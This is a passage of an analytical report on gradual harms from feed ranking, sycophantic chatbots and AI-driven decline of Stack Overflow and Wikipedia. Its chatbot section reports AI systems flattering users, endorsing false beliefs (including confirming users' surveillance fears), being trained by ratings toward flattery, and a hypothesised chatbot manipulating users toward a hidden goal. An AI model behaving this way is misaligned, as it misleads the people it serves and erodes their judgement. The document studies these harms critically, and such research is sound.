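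Heavy users are the most obvious minority to study. Some of Meta's data on teenagers became public because New Mexico sued the company. The 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. Meta also reported, in an internal presentation from 2022, that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram over one week showed signs of problematic use.

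### The lawsuits over addictive design

Individuals, school districts and governments have filed thousands of lawsuits in the United States accusing social media companies of designing their products to be addictive. Most concern young people's mental health, which the political experiments hardly address. The lawsuits also cover features other than ranking, such as *autoplay*, which starts the next video automatically, and *infinite scroll*, which removes any natural place to stop.

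In March 2026, the jury in the first Los Angeles trial found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman (Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She was awarded $6 million in total, and Meta has appealed. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second trial began in October, but Meta settled within days and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). None of these settlements decided whether the products caused the harm.

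The New Mexico case produced the most detailed findings. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had designed features to increase engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that its platforms had substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis. A diagram in one of Meta's presentations showed fewer notifications leading to fewer visits and then to less time spent. Meta's friend suggestions also connected adults who sought out children with more children, because the system predicted they would respond.

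Biedscheid held Meta responsible for its share of the crisis, while accepting that poverty, abuse and other companies' platforms had also contributed. The appeals court in the leaded petrol case had reasoned similarly when it let regulators count lead from petrol on top of lead from food and paint. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares Meta's position to that of lead paint manufacturers.

The evidence on how much harm social media did was much weaker than that on lead. New Mexico high school students who used it more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. An expert, Zachary Ward, adjusted for other causes recorded in the 2023 survey and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had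 without social media. However, a single survey cannot show whether the concern or the social media use came first, and its questions may have missed important differences between the children. Another expert, Jean Twenge, testified that in experiments, people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed. This is evidence that social media causes harm, but it does not show how much of the harm comes from ranking.

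Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm over five years, but refused to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms (PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. The limit applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal (PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). A time limit would reduce the heaviest users' exposure but leave the ranking of posts unchanged. European law instead requires the largest platforms to assess such risks themselves.

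### Cause, persistence and resilience

AI ranking caused Twitter users to see angrier and more partisan posts, and on X it changed some political opinions. The evidence that ranking makes people hate their political opponents is weaker, because it comes mainly from an experiment in which researchers, rather than the company, decided which posts to move within the feed. Social media probably harms some teenagers' mental health, but nobody has separated the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, endless scrolling or lost sleep.

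Ranking can keep influencing what people see after they switch it off, because they may still follow accounts it led them to. Its emotional effects seem to fade quickly. There is no good evidence that opinions keep shifting with each year of exposure, but no trial has lasted long enough to rule it out.

*Does it make other harms worse, or reduce the ability to recover?* The clearest sign comes from New Mexico, where a psychiatrist testified that children waiting for psychiatric beds were sleeping in emergency room hallways and that staff were "drowning". This is what Bales means by institutions running out of capacity, and a hospital this overstretched would also struggle to cope with a disaster. Social media is only one of the causes, and New Mexico already had too few services for young people.

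Ranking may also make it harder for people to agree on the facts in an emergency. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. But none of the experiments tested whether people with ranked feeds are less likely to believe an evacuation order or help a neighbour who votes differently. Researchers could test this by surveying participants in a long feed trial after a storm or flood.

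## Chatbots trained to please their users

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Training a chatbot on users' reactions can therefore change what it says. One result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In experiments, a single sycophantic conversation has changed how people judged their own quarrels. Researchers have much less evidence on whether such effects last or build up.

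### How ratings reward flattery

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several *reward signals*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

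Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles, and their own figures show that the business would lose money. A frank reply points this out, while a flattering one praises their courage. With invented scores, the weight on user ratings decides which reply the training rewards:

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and usefulness | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
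| **Total if the rating counts half** | **1.05** | **0.95** |
| **Total if the rating counts fully** | **1.30** | **1.40** |

The result reverses once the rating counts for more than three-quarters, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Users also rate a reply when they read it, months before they find out whether the candles sell.

Sycophancy has causes other than ratings. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) cites recent work in which models became sycophantic even though researchers had carefully filtered the training data. This happened both when the models learned from people's preferences and when they learned from example answers.

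### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

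Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran standard tests of maths, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it.

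The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. Each change had also looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have together caused the problem. Officials in British Columbia had the same difficulty when they assessed wells one at a time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

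This correction took less than a week, whereas leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings. But the change in GPT-4o was sudden, so people could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same change had come in twenty small steps over two years, each step would have been harder to notice, and users might have preferred each new version to the last.

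### What flattering advice does in one conversation

On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

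This figure is hard to interpret, because a model answering at random would have scored about 50 per cent. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem in one test by giving a model both sides of the same quarrel and counting it as sycophantic if it clears both people. Cheng and colleagues also tried statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, where endorsement is harder to excuse. When the models took a clear position on these, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

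The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, the advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person.

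The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Part of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured the effects right after the conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while another group used no AI. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

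After the chats, people who leaned in opposite directions were closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chats would push people further apart, as would have happened if the chatbot had simply reinforced people's views. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still did not push them significantly further apart than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users pick up useful facts and counterarguments, and discount the flattery they have come to expect.

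Both sets of results may be right. A chatbot can supply relevant facts about an investment, but it gets only one side of a quarrel and may have little to add except an opinion.

The experiments also got different results on whether flattery attracts users, perhaps because they tested different levels of it. Cheng and colleagues compared a typical level of flattery with disapproval and found that people preferred the flattering chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with an extreme one and found that the extra sycophancy made people enjoy the chatbot slightly less and find it less useful. People may like roughly the amount they already get. If so, companies have little commercial reason to increase or reduce sycophancy.

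### Trials lasting weeks or months

To find out whether effects build up, researchers have to follow people over many conversations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned participants to different ways of communicating with the chatbot and different types of conversation, and examined outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with other people. Li and colleagues point out that the updated report found no significant effects of these assignments.

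People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial also compared kinds of chatbot use with each other, so it would have missed any harm or benefit they all shared.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some had no assigned AI, while the others discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions. Uncritical support could do harm on the topics they discussed, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

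People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. However, they spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a steady build-up. But people felt better understood from one session to the next, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether the effects would grow or level off over months, and the trial did not follow people after they stopped.

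Researchers have also found a way to vary the dose, which was a major difficulty in comparing chatbots with lead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they adjusted a model's internal workings so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and had people talk to it daily for 20 sessions. The same method could vary the amount of flattery.

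The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to artificial friends, partners and fictional characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Those who had used the service most intensively at the start tended to remain heavy users, and people who kept up heavy use reported less time with others in person and lower well-being.

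The association was tiny. For someone who started one standard deviation above average in intensity, the path through continued use corresponded to a drop in well-being of 0.03 standard deviations, equivalent to less than half a point on an IQ scale. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not respond to it, and they may have fared differently.

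In the studies mentioned earlier, AI companions briefly relieved loneliness. Those findings are compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues if the conversations also take up time that people would otherwise spend with friends.

### Conversations that may reduce a user's autonomy

Anthropic has studied ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions.

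About 0.076 per cent of the conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of these, Claude told people who thought they were being watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". The most common problem was Claude endorsing something the user already believed, and it rarely invented falsehoods. Typically the user asked for confirmation, received it and built a larger theory on it, so most of the patterns the researchers identified grew worse during the conversation.

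Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, because people do not always return to tell a chatbot about their regrets, or lower, because of classification errors. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

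The risk varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased, especially from about June 2025. People discussed riskier topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. Part of the increase could still come from a change in which conversations get rated. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so worrying conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again by the end of the period.

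Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, even when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were not above average when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore learn about the harms that users notice but might reinforce the ones they do not.

Anthropic also has a model that scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to provoke disempowering ones. This neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor increased it substantially, so training with the model would probably not have solved the problem.

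### From a rate to a number of people

A rate below one in a thousand can still mean a lot of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs

The rate for signs of an adopted belief implies 48,000 cases a day. If even one in a hundred of those led to a broken marriage or lost savings, 480 people a day would be harmed in this way. That would be a public health problem and a good reason to spend money on prevention, whether or not it made society more fragile.

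To know whether the harm accumulates, we also need to know how long it lasts. Epidemiologists estimate the number of people who have a condition by multiplying the number of new cases a day by the average duration in days. If each of the 76,000 conversations harmed a different person, the result would be:

| How long the effect lasts | People affected at any one time |
|---|---|
| One day | 76,000 |
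| One week | 532,000 |
| One year | 27.7 million |
| For life | Rises by 27.7 million a year at first |

All four rows have the same daily count, but in the first three the number levels off unless use grows. Only the last row resembles the drained marsh. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately and did not follow users over time, so their data cannot show which row is closest to reality.

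The table probably also overstates the number of people, because some users have many such conversations. If each affected person had 100 a year, only 277,000 people would be affected, though they might be much worse off.

A rate per conversation can also make the risk to one person look too small. Someone who talks to a chatbot three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. If the risk were the same each time, they would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one severe case that year. In practice the chance is probably much lower for someone who mainly asks about software, and much higher for someone in a crisis.

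### How acceptable replies could add up to harm

Li and colleagues, who introduced the term *trajectory neglect*, suggest several ways in which a series of replies could do harm that no single reply does. Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible. A request for personal information can be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Details a person shares on separate occasions can reveal much more when combined. The order of the replies can also matter, and a later reply may correct an earlier mistake.

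They also suggest that chatbots could adapt to people more closely than feeds do. If a user objects to an argument, the chatbot can write a new one that answers the objection. A user who explains why a suggestion hurt helps the chatbot give better advice, but also reveals a vulnerability. If the chatbot has a memory, a wrong assumption it makes on Monday can still affect its advice on Friday. Because many people use the same assistant for work, shopping and relationships, what it infers in one area can affect its advice in another. Few outsiders would notice these effects, since the conversations are private.

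In the main example, a chatbot's agreeable replies encourage a user to return and disclose more about a long-running conflict. The chatbot records the user's insecurities and later uses them to steer the user towards a goal it does not reveal. The flattery would have made both the loss of privacy and the manipulation easier.

Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They have not established that chatbots influence people more than feeds do, and none of the studies they cite shows the whole sequence from flattery to manipulation. They do not claim that repeated use is generally harmful.

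Some evidence supports parts of the idea. The false beliefs in the Claude conversations often grew as the conversations went on. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that had no memory, which suggests that memory is not essential.

Li and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis by varying repetition, topic order, memory settings and the pauses between sessions. Tests with simulated users can show whether a chatbot becomes more agreeable over time, but finding out whether anyone becomes dependent on it requires studying people. Monitoring real users for harmful patterns would require access to sensitive conversations, which could damage their privacy.

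### Whether newer models flatter less

In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user pushed back over five messages. The models tended to give in. They probably do so less in ordinary use, because the team designed the 500 scenarios to provoke sycophancy. The team wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that had already made another model give in.

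When told to put accuracy first, the models kept to the facts, but their replies became cold and could seem to dismiss users' feelings. Someone whose friends have just humiliated them for believing the earth is flat needs to hear that it is round, but a lecture on physics may drive them away. A test that counts any sympathy as sycophancy would still give the lecture a good score.

Other measurements are more favourable. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found that more capable ones reversed their position less often. The rates ranged from 5.3 per cent of topics for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, an open-source model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the first replies of 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Companies can evidently limit sycophancy but have not eliminated it.

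### How well this fits the accumulative hypothesis

*Does AI cause the harm?* It does over a single conversation or a few weeks. In randomised experiments, flattering chatbots made people surer that they were right and slightly less satisfied with their social lives than other chatbots did. It is less clear that people would be better off without a chatbot, and chatbot advice seems to help with everyday economic decisions. The link between heavy use and lower well-being may not be causal.

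Nobody knows whether the harm persists, or whether it grows with exposure. People often keep using a companion chatbot for a year, but that does not mean each month adds to the harm. Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that gives people either a flattering or a neutral chatbot for six months, then gives everyone the neutral one and surveys them again six months later.

*Does it make other harms worse, or reduce the ability to recover?* It could, because people depend on friends and neighbours after a disaster, and flattery seems to make them less willing to make up after quarrels. Someone whose chatbot has agreed that the government is persecuting them may also ignore an evacuation order. But no study has tested how heavy users behave in an emergency, and in the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic version spent about as much time with others as people who used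 the neutral one.

Chatbots can also cause harm suddenly, without slowly changing each user. Hundreds of millions of people rely on a few models, so a bad update can affect all of a model's users within days. If an update like the GPT-4o update arrived during an epidemic, it could encourage many frightened people to act on impulse at the same time. Having so many people on one model also makes the error easier to fix, since one company can restore the old version for everyone.

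## Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and the supply of public knowledge

A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still do gradual harm by giving people good answers in private. For years, programmers posted their questions on Stack Overflow, a website where strangers answered them and anyone could read the answers. Many now ask AI instead. If people stop publishing what they work out, the result may be *epistemic erosion*, a gradual decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge. Stack Overflow now receives less than 1 per cent as many new questions as it did in 2014. AI is probably the main reason, but it is much harder to tell how much knowledge the world has lost.

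### From public answers to private ones

Suppose an update makes a popular program crash. In 2015, someone would probably have asked about it on Stack Overflow. Another user would have posted a fix, others would have voted on it, and a year later somebody might have added that the fix no longer worked in the latest version. Anyone with the same problem could have found that page through a search engine.

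If people all ask chatbots instead of posting on a public forum, each of them may get a good answer faster, but that answer stays in a private chat history. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) points out that five members of a team can now ask the same question and get five slightly different answers. If one of those answers is wrong, no passing expert will see it and correct it.

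AI models learned much of their programming knowledge from these public pages, so future models may also have less to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, add that a company running a chatbot can still learn from its users' questions, while the public and rival companies cannot. Some of the knowledge missing from public sites is therefore now held by private companies.

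The problem is older than chatbots. Wikipedia supplies facts for the information boxes in Google's search results, which give people less reason to visit the site. Researchers call this the *paradox of re-use*.

### What happened after ChatGPT's release

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weekly posts (questions and answers) had fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000. A simple comparison of 2022 with 2023 would have overstated ChatGPT's effect by including part of this older decline.

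To avoid that mistake, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. They chose the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and two mathematics sites because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics in early 2023. For example, if posts had fallen by 28 per cent on Stack Overflow and by 4 per cent on the other sites, Stack Overflow would have had 0.72 ÷ 0.96 = 75 per cent of the posts expected without ChatGPT, so the estimated effect would have been a drop of 25 per cent.

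Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an estimated average of 15 per cent over the first six months, with the drop reaching about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The estimate for questions alone was an average drop of 10 per cent, and is less certain. The method assumes that all five sites would otherwise have followed similar paths, as they had during 2022. It probably understates the effect, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT despite the restrictions there.

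Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and found a drop of about 20 per cent within 15 weeks. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no effect on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

Nobody can repeat the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues for later years. Good models have since become available in Russia and China, and models have become able to do mathematics, so the four comparison sites no longer show what would have happened without AI.

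### Stack Overflow in 2026

KIberblick took these monthly totals from Stack Overflow's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The figures are approximate. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026 (*Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, 2026), while KIberblick later found 1,175. The database also leaves out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete older questions, so the real decline was probably steeper than the figures show.

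The monthly number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blame the site's moderators. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes newcomers struggling to ask a question without a moderator immediately closing it. PPC Land cites research in which 49 per cent of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

But the older decline was too slow to explain the present figure. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026, 60 times the actual number.

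AI is the obvious explanation for most of the gap, although a shrinking site can also drive people away by itself. Experts get less recognition for answering when there are fewer visitors, and as they leave, the remaining visitors have less reason to ask. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 contributors in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. People who still want the service may lose it because others chose something more convenient, as happened with the passenger train to Ithaca.

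Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), an executive argued that people still use the site's knowledge when they ask an AI tool trained on it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents were visiting less for simple questions, but 16 per cent were visiting more to check the sources of AI answers. The site keeps an archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, though each year fewer of them will apply to the software people use.

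### Wikipedia and AI summaries in search

Wikipedia's losses have been much smaller. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported about 8 per cent fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to AI and search summaries, according to the Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* says the foundation also mentioned social media.

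The foundation discovered that some visitors who looked human were bots designed to avoid detection, so it reclassified the traffic from March to August 2025 before calculating the figure. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, the comparison exaggerates the decline.

Wikipedia's decline also began before chatbots. Henner (2026) writes in *Wikipedia at 25* that page views have fallen by 9 per cent since 2016 while the internet has grown by 83 per cent, so Wikipedia's readership has roughly halved relative to the size of the internet. ChatGPT existed for only about three of those years. Even so, a draft plan from the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) treats the recent fall in page views and visits from Google as lasting.

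A drop in readers doesn't immediately make articles worse, but the Wikimedia Foundation is concerned that fewer visits may eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. There is some evidence that writing has declined as well as reading. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

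The best evidence on search summaries comes from a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. PPC Land reports that showing Google's AI Overviews above the search results reduced clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8 per cent, and that people did not rate their experience any better with the summaries. A separate analysis by the marketing company Ahrefs linked the summaries with 58 per cent fewer clicks on the top result, but this was a correlation, and the searches that trigger a summary may differ from the rest. The experiment did not test whether sites published less after losing visits.

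### Whether the lost questions mattered

The optimistic view is that chatbots have taken over repetitive questions and left people to discuss new ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that supports this view for the months after ChatGPT's launch. Stack Overflow questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,700 a month.

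This was reassuring at the time, but it no longer describes the site. The percentages imply that people had been asking about 43,000 questions a month with new combinations of topics. In September 2026 they asked fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind, so the monthly number of novel questions has also fallen by at least 97 per cent.

Even in the first six months, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign that ChatGPT was mainly replacing poor posts. The votes that posts received hardly changed. Posting fell by 8 per cent among first-time users, but by more than a fifth among users with one to 100 earlier posts and by about 15 per cent among those with more. Exact duplicates could not explain much of the decline, since an earlier study had estimated that they made up only about 3 per cent of posts.

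People may still be asking the novel questions elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. Many software projects also run their own public forums, and if the questions moved there, strangers would still get most of the benefit. Counting questions on one site therefore cannot show whether people have stopped sharing knowledge or now share it elsewhere.

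### How good advice could deplete shared knowledge

Peterson used the term *knowledge collapse* for a "progressive narrowing over time", as quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). In Peterson's model, people can either learn from the full range of sources or pay less to learn from AI, which mainly returns the most common views. If enough of them choose AI, rare ideas drop out of what the community knows. Collapse is not inevitable, because people who realise that rare ideas are valuable have a reason to look for them, but they may not know what they are missing.

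Acemoglu and colleagues describe a different process, in which AI depletes shared knowledge because its advice is accurate. A good decision in their model needs *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as the symptoms of one patient. The process has five steps:

1. Someone who makes an effort to learn finds out about their own case and also adds a little to general knowledge.
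2. They choose how much effort to make by considering only the benefit to themselves.
3. AI gives them accurate advice about their case, so they make less effort and contribute less.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and without enough new contributions the stock shrinks.
5. Knowing about one case is less useful when general knowledge is poor, so people have even less reason to learn.

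The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

new stock = 1 ÷ (drift + 1 ÷ (old stock + contributions))

Drift measures how fast the world changes. With a drift of 0.1 and contributions of 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If AI permanently cuts contributions to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and eventually levels off at about 3.6. The stock vanishes only if contributions keep shrinking as it shrinks.

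Whether this happens depends on the *elasticity of effort*, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When very little general knowledge is left, reducing the stock to a tenth of its size reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a tenth, so the stock can recover. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to a thousandth, and the stock disappears.

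| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | General knowledge survives, but better AI means less of it |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | It survives only if the stock starts above a tipping point, which rises as AI improves |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | It vanishes, however large the stock was at the start |

An elasticity of 4 would be a strong response, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured the real value, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. The elasticity probably varies between fields. Doctors have to complete years of training whatever their software can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such requirements make collapse less likely. Stack Overflow's decline does not establish the elasticity, because a programmer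 who stops posting may still be learning.

Other assumptions also make the model pessimistic. The model assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, but a programmer can often paste in a working fix without understanding it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model never overlap, so older people can't teach younger ones.

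The basic version also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. But in 2026 AI helped solve major open problems in mathematics, and a published proof is public knowledge whoever or whatever discovered it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which AI generates some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge can then still fall a long way, but not to zero. How much this helps outside mathematics depends on whether people can check what AI produces. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, but a tip about a faulty printer is hard to check without the printer.

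In the model, people can be better off with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the best policy would be a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this policy politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient who needed the best available advice, especially while the elasticity is unknown.

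The model also supports the less drastic remedy of helping people pool what they learn, which improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. Stack Overflow is testing a service where AI agents publish and verify solutions, which might make some of the private answers public.

### Model collapse

A shortage of human writing could also harm AI models. As AI output fills the web, developers may train new models on text that older models wrote. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation learns from the output of the one before, with rare material disappearing first, an effect they called *model collapse*.

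Suppose a model learns from 100 forum posts, one of which explains a rare bug, and then writes 100 new posts, each with a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the bug. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a model that learns only from the new posts cannot recover the information. If each model learns only from the previous model's posts, the chance that all mention of the bug has disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five rounds and 84 per cent after ten. A fact that appears in 30 of the original posts has almost no chance of disappearing in the first round.

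The example assumes that developers throw away the old posts each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that model collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it. If they did this in the example, every later model would still learn from the original post about the bug. After ten rounds, that post would be one of 1,100, even if no model had mentioned the bug again.

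Keeping the original data does not make synthetic data equally good. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which a model trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data performed worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real data in every round of training, but this requires people to keep producing it.

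Old posts also contain nothing about next year's software. Models can learn about new software from manuals and published code, and developers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, so losing forum posts would not necessarily make models worse at programming. The loss may matter more for problems that manuals don't mention and people discover only by using a product.

### Cause, duration and the ability to recover

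AI clearly caused part of Stack Overflow's decline in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and probably most of the decline since then. It did not cause the fall before late 2022. Search summaries reduce visits to other websites, but the evidence that AI has reduced what people write for Wikipedia is weaker.

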